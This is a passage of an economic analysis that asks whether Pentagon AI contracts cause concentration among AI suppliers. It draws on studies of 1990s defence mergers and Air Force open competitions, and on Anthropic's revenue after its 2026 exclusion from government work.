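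The share of contracts that attract two or more bidders also depends on how it is measured. It is usually 50 to 60 per cent by value, though only 15 to 40 per cent for major weapons and equipment. It rises to around 90 per cent by number of contracts, presumably because the Pentagon makes many small purchases that several companies could supply. An official could therefore call AI buying highly competitive even if most of the money went to one platform without competing bids.

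A Pentagon report lists several causes of consolidation in the defence industry, including cheap borrowing and long gaps between big weapons programmes, which drove losing bidders out of the market. People often blame the Pentagon itself for the mergers of the 1990s. At a 1993 dinner that became known as "the last supper", William Perry, then the deputy defence secretary, urged executives to combine because budget cuts would leave too little work for them all. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) rejects the idea that consolidation depended on this push, and argues that the story puts too much weight on a few decisions. Defence mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military budgets were falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of budget growth after September 2001.

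The causes of the 1990s defence mergers don't fit AI very well. Weapons makers merged because their main customer was spending less, whereas AI companies are growing fast and sell mostly to civilians. A lab that loses a Pentagon competition can rely on income from its other customers and bid again a year later. The 1990s are probably a better guide to how having few suppliers affects the Pentagon than to why AI companies might merge.

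### What the mergers did to military buying

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, analysed records of 4.3 million contract awards and contract changes from 1985 to 2001. They sorted the spending into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles or ships, and measured how concentrated each one was using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for a market split equally among ten companies.

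Carril and Duggan studied the effects of market concentration using four large mergers, which affected some markets far more than others. Simply comparing concentrated markets with the rest would be misleading, because a company with a much better product may win both a large market share and contracts without competition, without either causing the other. When Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, for example, Martin Marietta had about 21 per cent of the market for weapons such as guns and Lockheed had almost none, so the merger barely changed that market. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22 per cent and Martin Marietta 5 per cent, so the merger alone would raise the index by about 0.02. If concentration changes how the Pentagon buys, its methods should have changed more for missiles than for guns.

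The study also tested whether the results arose because companies merged where they already expected easier contracts. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman planned to merge in 1997, but the Justice Department stopped them. Awards without competition did not increase in the markets that this merger would have affected, so the companies' expectations probably don't explain the results.

The mergers reduced competition. Carril and Duggan's estimates imply that a merger between two companies with 10 per cent of a market each would have raised the share of Pentagon money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 per cent. It would also have raised the share in cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's costs and adds a fee, by about 5 points from an average of 15 per cent. Federal officials regard both kinds of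 contract as more likely to waste money.

But Carril and Duggan found no good evidence that the Pentagon paid more. Spending fell somewhat in the markets that the mergers affected most, although this result is statistically weak and the data do not separate prices from quantities. Across 194 large weapons programmes, costs at companies that merged rose by one or two per cent relative to the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They admit that this comparison would miss a price rise across the whole industry.

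Their explanation is that the Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, so a supplier that overcharges today risks losing the next contract. The Pentagon has much less of this power over AI companies. Nvidia and Amazon could manage without its business, so a threat to buy elsewhere would worry them less than it would a torpedo maker. A loss of competition in AI could therefore cost the Pentagon more than the mergers of the 1990s did. However, it can compare the price it pays for a cloud service or a chatbot with what a bank pays, which it cannot do for a torpedo.

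The study is about how concentration affects military buying, so it cannot show whether military buying causes concentration, as critics of the AI contracts fear.

### Open and narrow competitions

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on that in *Opening up Military Innovation*. They studied what happened to small firms after they won early research money from the Air Force. In a conventional competition, the Air Force described what it wanted in detail, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

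Winners usually do better than losers, but perhaps only because the Air Force picked good firms. Three officials scored each application independently, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above that cutoff with firms just below it, which were probably very similar apart from the award. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the firms until early 2023.

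| What happened later | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a conventional one |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the research programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| More awards from the same research programme | No effect | More likely |

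A first open award was worth only about $50,000, a third of a conventional one, yet it increased a firm's chance of raising venture capital by an amount well above the average chance in the sample. Howell and colleagues think winners could show investors that a very large customer was interested, while the Air Force learned about technologies it had not known to ask for. Winning an open competition also helped firms that had previously entered conventional ones, so the younger firms that open competitions attracted do not seem to explain the results.

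Anduril won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. In 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft. Anduril already had venture capital and might have succeeded without that first contract, so the comparison of near-winners is much better evidence than Anduril's record. Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon for the research, but the scoring system left little room for anyone to bias the results.

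Much of this study supports defenders of military buying, because it shows that the Pentagon can help new suppliers grow at low cost. But the results for conventional competitions support the critics. Those competitions had no measurable effect on innovation and made the same firms more likely to win again. How officials design a competition may matter as much as how much they spend.

Like the open competitions, the labs' 2025 prototype agreements had very broad aims, but they went to firms that were already well known. Investors learn much more about an unknown start-up from a $50,000 award than about Google from a contract worth up to $200 million. The effect should therefore be much weaker for the leading labs than for a young company such as Reflection. The study also measured whether a firm obtained any investment or any contract, which is a much lower bar than leading a market.

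### What the contracts are worth to AI companies

Anthropic's prototype agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. How large that is relative to the company's revenue depends on the date, because revenue has grown so fast. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* put revenue at a yearly rate of roughly $14 billion in February 2026, and $47 billion by the time the company filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which is a yearly rate of $68 billion.

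| Date | Anthropic's revenue, at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Draft listing papers, 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |

By the third quarter, the two-year ceiling equalled little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. Google's revenue is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so $100 million a year is at most 0.05 per cent of it. xAI is harder to assess because it is now part of SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. The contract could provide at least one per cent of OpenAI's revenue only if OpenAI earned $10 billion a year or less. These shares are upper limits because they assume the Pentagon spends the full ceiling, and it committed only about one per cent of OpenAI's ceiling at signing.

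Palantir is an exception, since the US government still provides about two-fifths of its revenue. If military contracts change which firms lead any part of the AI market, it will most likely be data platforms.

A small contract can still be valuable if it helps a company get the clearances that give it a head start on classified work. Other customers may also trust a product more because the military uses it. A trial can also lead to a larger contract. The 2027 budget request for Maven and a related system is $2.3 billion, more than 11 times the ceiling on one lab's agreement.

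Even winning all $2.3 billion would add only about 3 per cent to Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Direct income therefore poorly explains why leading labs want the work or why they lead their market. A contract more plausibly helps through clearances and reputation, but the evidence for this comes mainly from small firms, for whom an official customer makes much more difference.

### Anthropic's results after its exclusion

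If leading labs depended heavily on the Pentagon, Anthropic should have suffered when the government turned against it at the end of February 2026. The company feared it would, and MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reported its warning that it needed quick relief from the courts.

Anthropic's revenue then rose almost fivefold in about half a year. Third-quarter revenue was 45 per cent higher than in the second quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026), which used a slightly lower early figure. Investors were not put off either, and put in $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion shortly before the draft filing. On 2 November the company filed updated papers for its first sale of shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic,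 2026) states that it had applied to list the shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Deutscher (2026) reported larger losses in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. The slowdown probably had little to do with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing papers, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the poor reception of several Claude models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and strong competition from OpenAI.

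Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that the February orders could cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that the dispute could damage its reputation whoever won in court, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that customers were leaving.

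The case is strong evidence that a leading lab can prosper without selling to the Pentagon, but it does not show that the exclusion was harmless. Judge Lin blocked most of the orders within a month, so Anthropic never felt the full effect of the wider boycott. Demand for AI was also rising so quickly that the company could have lost billions in sales and still grown. Comparing its sales to military contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no Pentagon work would give a better estimate of the harm. If the contractors' spending on Claude grew much more slowly than the other companies' spending after February, most of the gap would probably be due to the ban.

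Anthropic may also be a poor guide to other companies. It had one of the best models in the world, plenty of money and thousands of business customers. A start-up whose first large customer was the Pentagon might not have survived until the court hearing. Losing only Pentagon sales also does a lab much less harm than being barred from selling to anyone. The Commerce Department briefly barred all sales of two of Anthropic's models in June, and the prospectus warned that this could happen again.

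### How concentrated the AI markets are

Estimates put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at 80 per cent or more, which alone would give that market a score of at least 0.64 on the concentration index that Carril and Duggan used. Nine in ten of the scores they calculated for military product markets were below 0.29. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because their product categories were broad and the estimates of Nvidia's share leave out most of its customers' in-house chips. Even so, the AI chip market is clearly more concentrated than most of the markets the Pentagon bought from in the 1990s, both before and after the mergers.

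Cloud computing is less concentrated, but the Pentagon has only four companies to choose from on its joint cloud contract. If they received equal amounts of work, the concentration score would be 0.25, and any unequal split would make it higher.

It is harder to give a figure for models, because the leader depends on what one counts. Anthropic has very large revenue, but Chinese open-weight models are also widely used, often without payment to the developer. Positions change quickly too: Anthropic's revenue multiplied within months, and by the third quarter it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI. The market is concentrated among a few leaders, but they keep overtaking each other and none is entrenched yet.

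There seems to be no sound public dataset on military AI spending. The public record has gaps on classified work and follow-on contracts, and officials often buy AI as part of something else, such as a cloud subscription or a drone. Carril and Duggan could safely ignore classified contracts because these made up only 1.4 per cent of spending in their data, but a study of frontier models that ignored them would miss some of the most important agreements.

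### Other reasons why a few companies lead

Most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers led their markets before it gave them contracts, and several causes of concentration would exist even if it bought no AI.

The cost of computing is probably the most important limit on competition in frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spend about $800 billion on compute, which is 4,000 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. Very few companies can persuade investors and suppliers to support spending on that scale, and the rest will struggle to train a competing frontier model, whatever the military does.

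Chips and data centres are scarce, so money is not always enough to secure them. When demand for Claude outran Anthropic's computing power, the company arranged for more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and rented a large data centre with ties to Elon Musk's businesses, Particle News reported. Google and Musk's xAI also compete with Anthropic. A newcomer without Anthropic's income would have to seek the same resources with less to offer suppliers. Scarcity favours companies that ordered early and increases the power of whoever allocates the chips, electricity or export licences.

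Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they have good reason to work where they can get enough computing power for their experiments. AI may now be adding to the advantage of firms that have that power. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research. Mowshowitz reads the company's central plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If the plan works, whoever has the best model will find it easier to build the next one, which could entrench a leader much faster than a military contract would.

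Security policy can still affect these causes indirectly, for example when officials decide who gets electricity at a federal site. But to show that the contracts themselves matter, a researcher would need to compare companies that were alike until one of them won a contract, and four famous labs are too few for that. The Pentagon could make this comparison possible for smaller companies by keeping the scores from its AI prototype competitions and sharing them with economists. They could then compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, as the Air Force allowed Howell and her colleagues to do.
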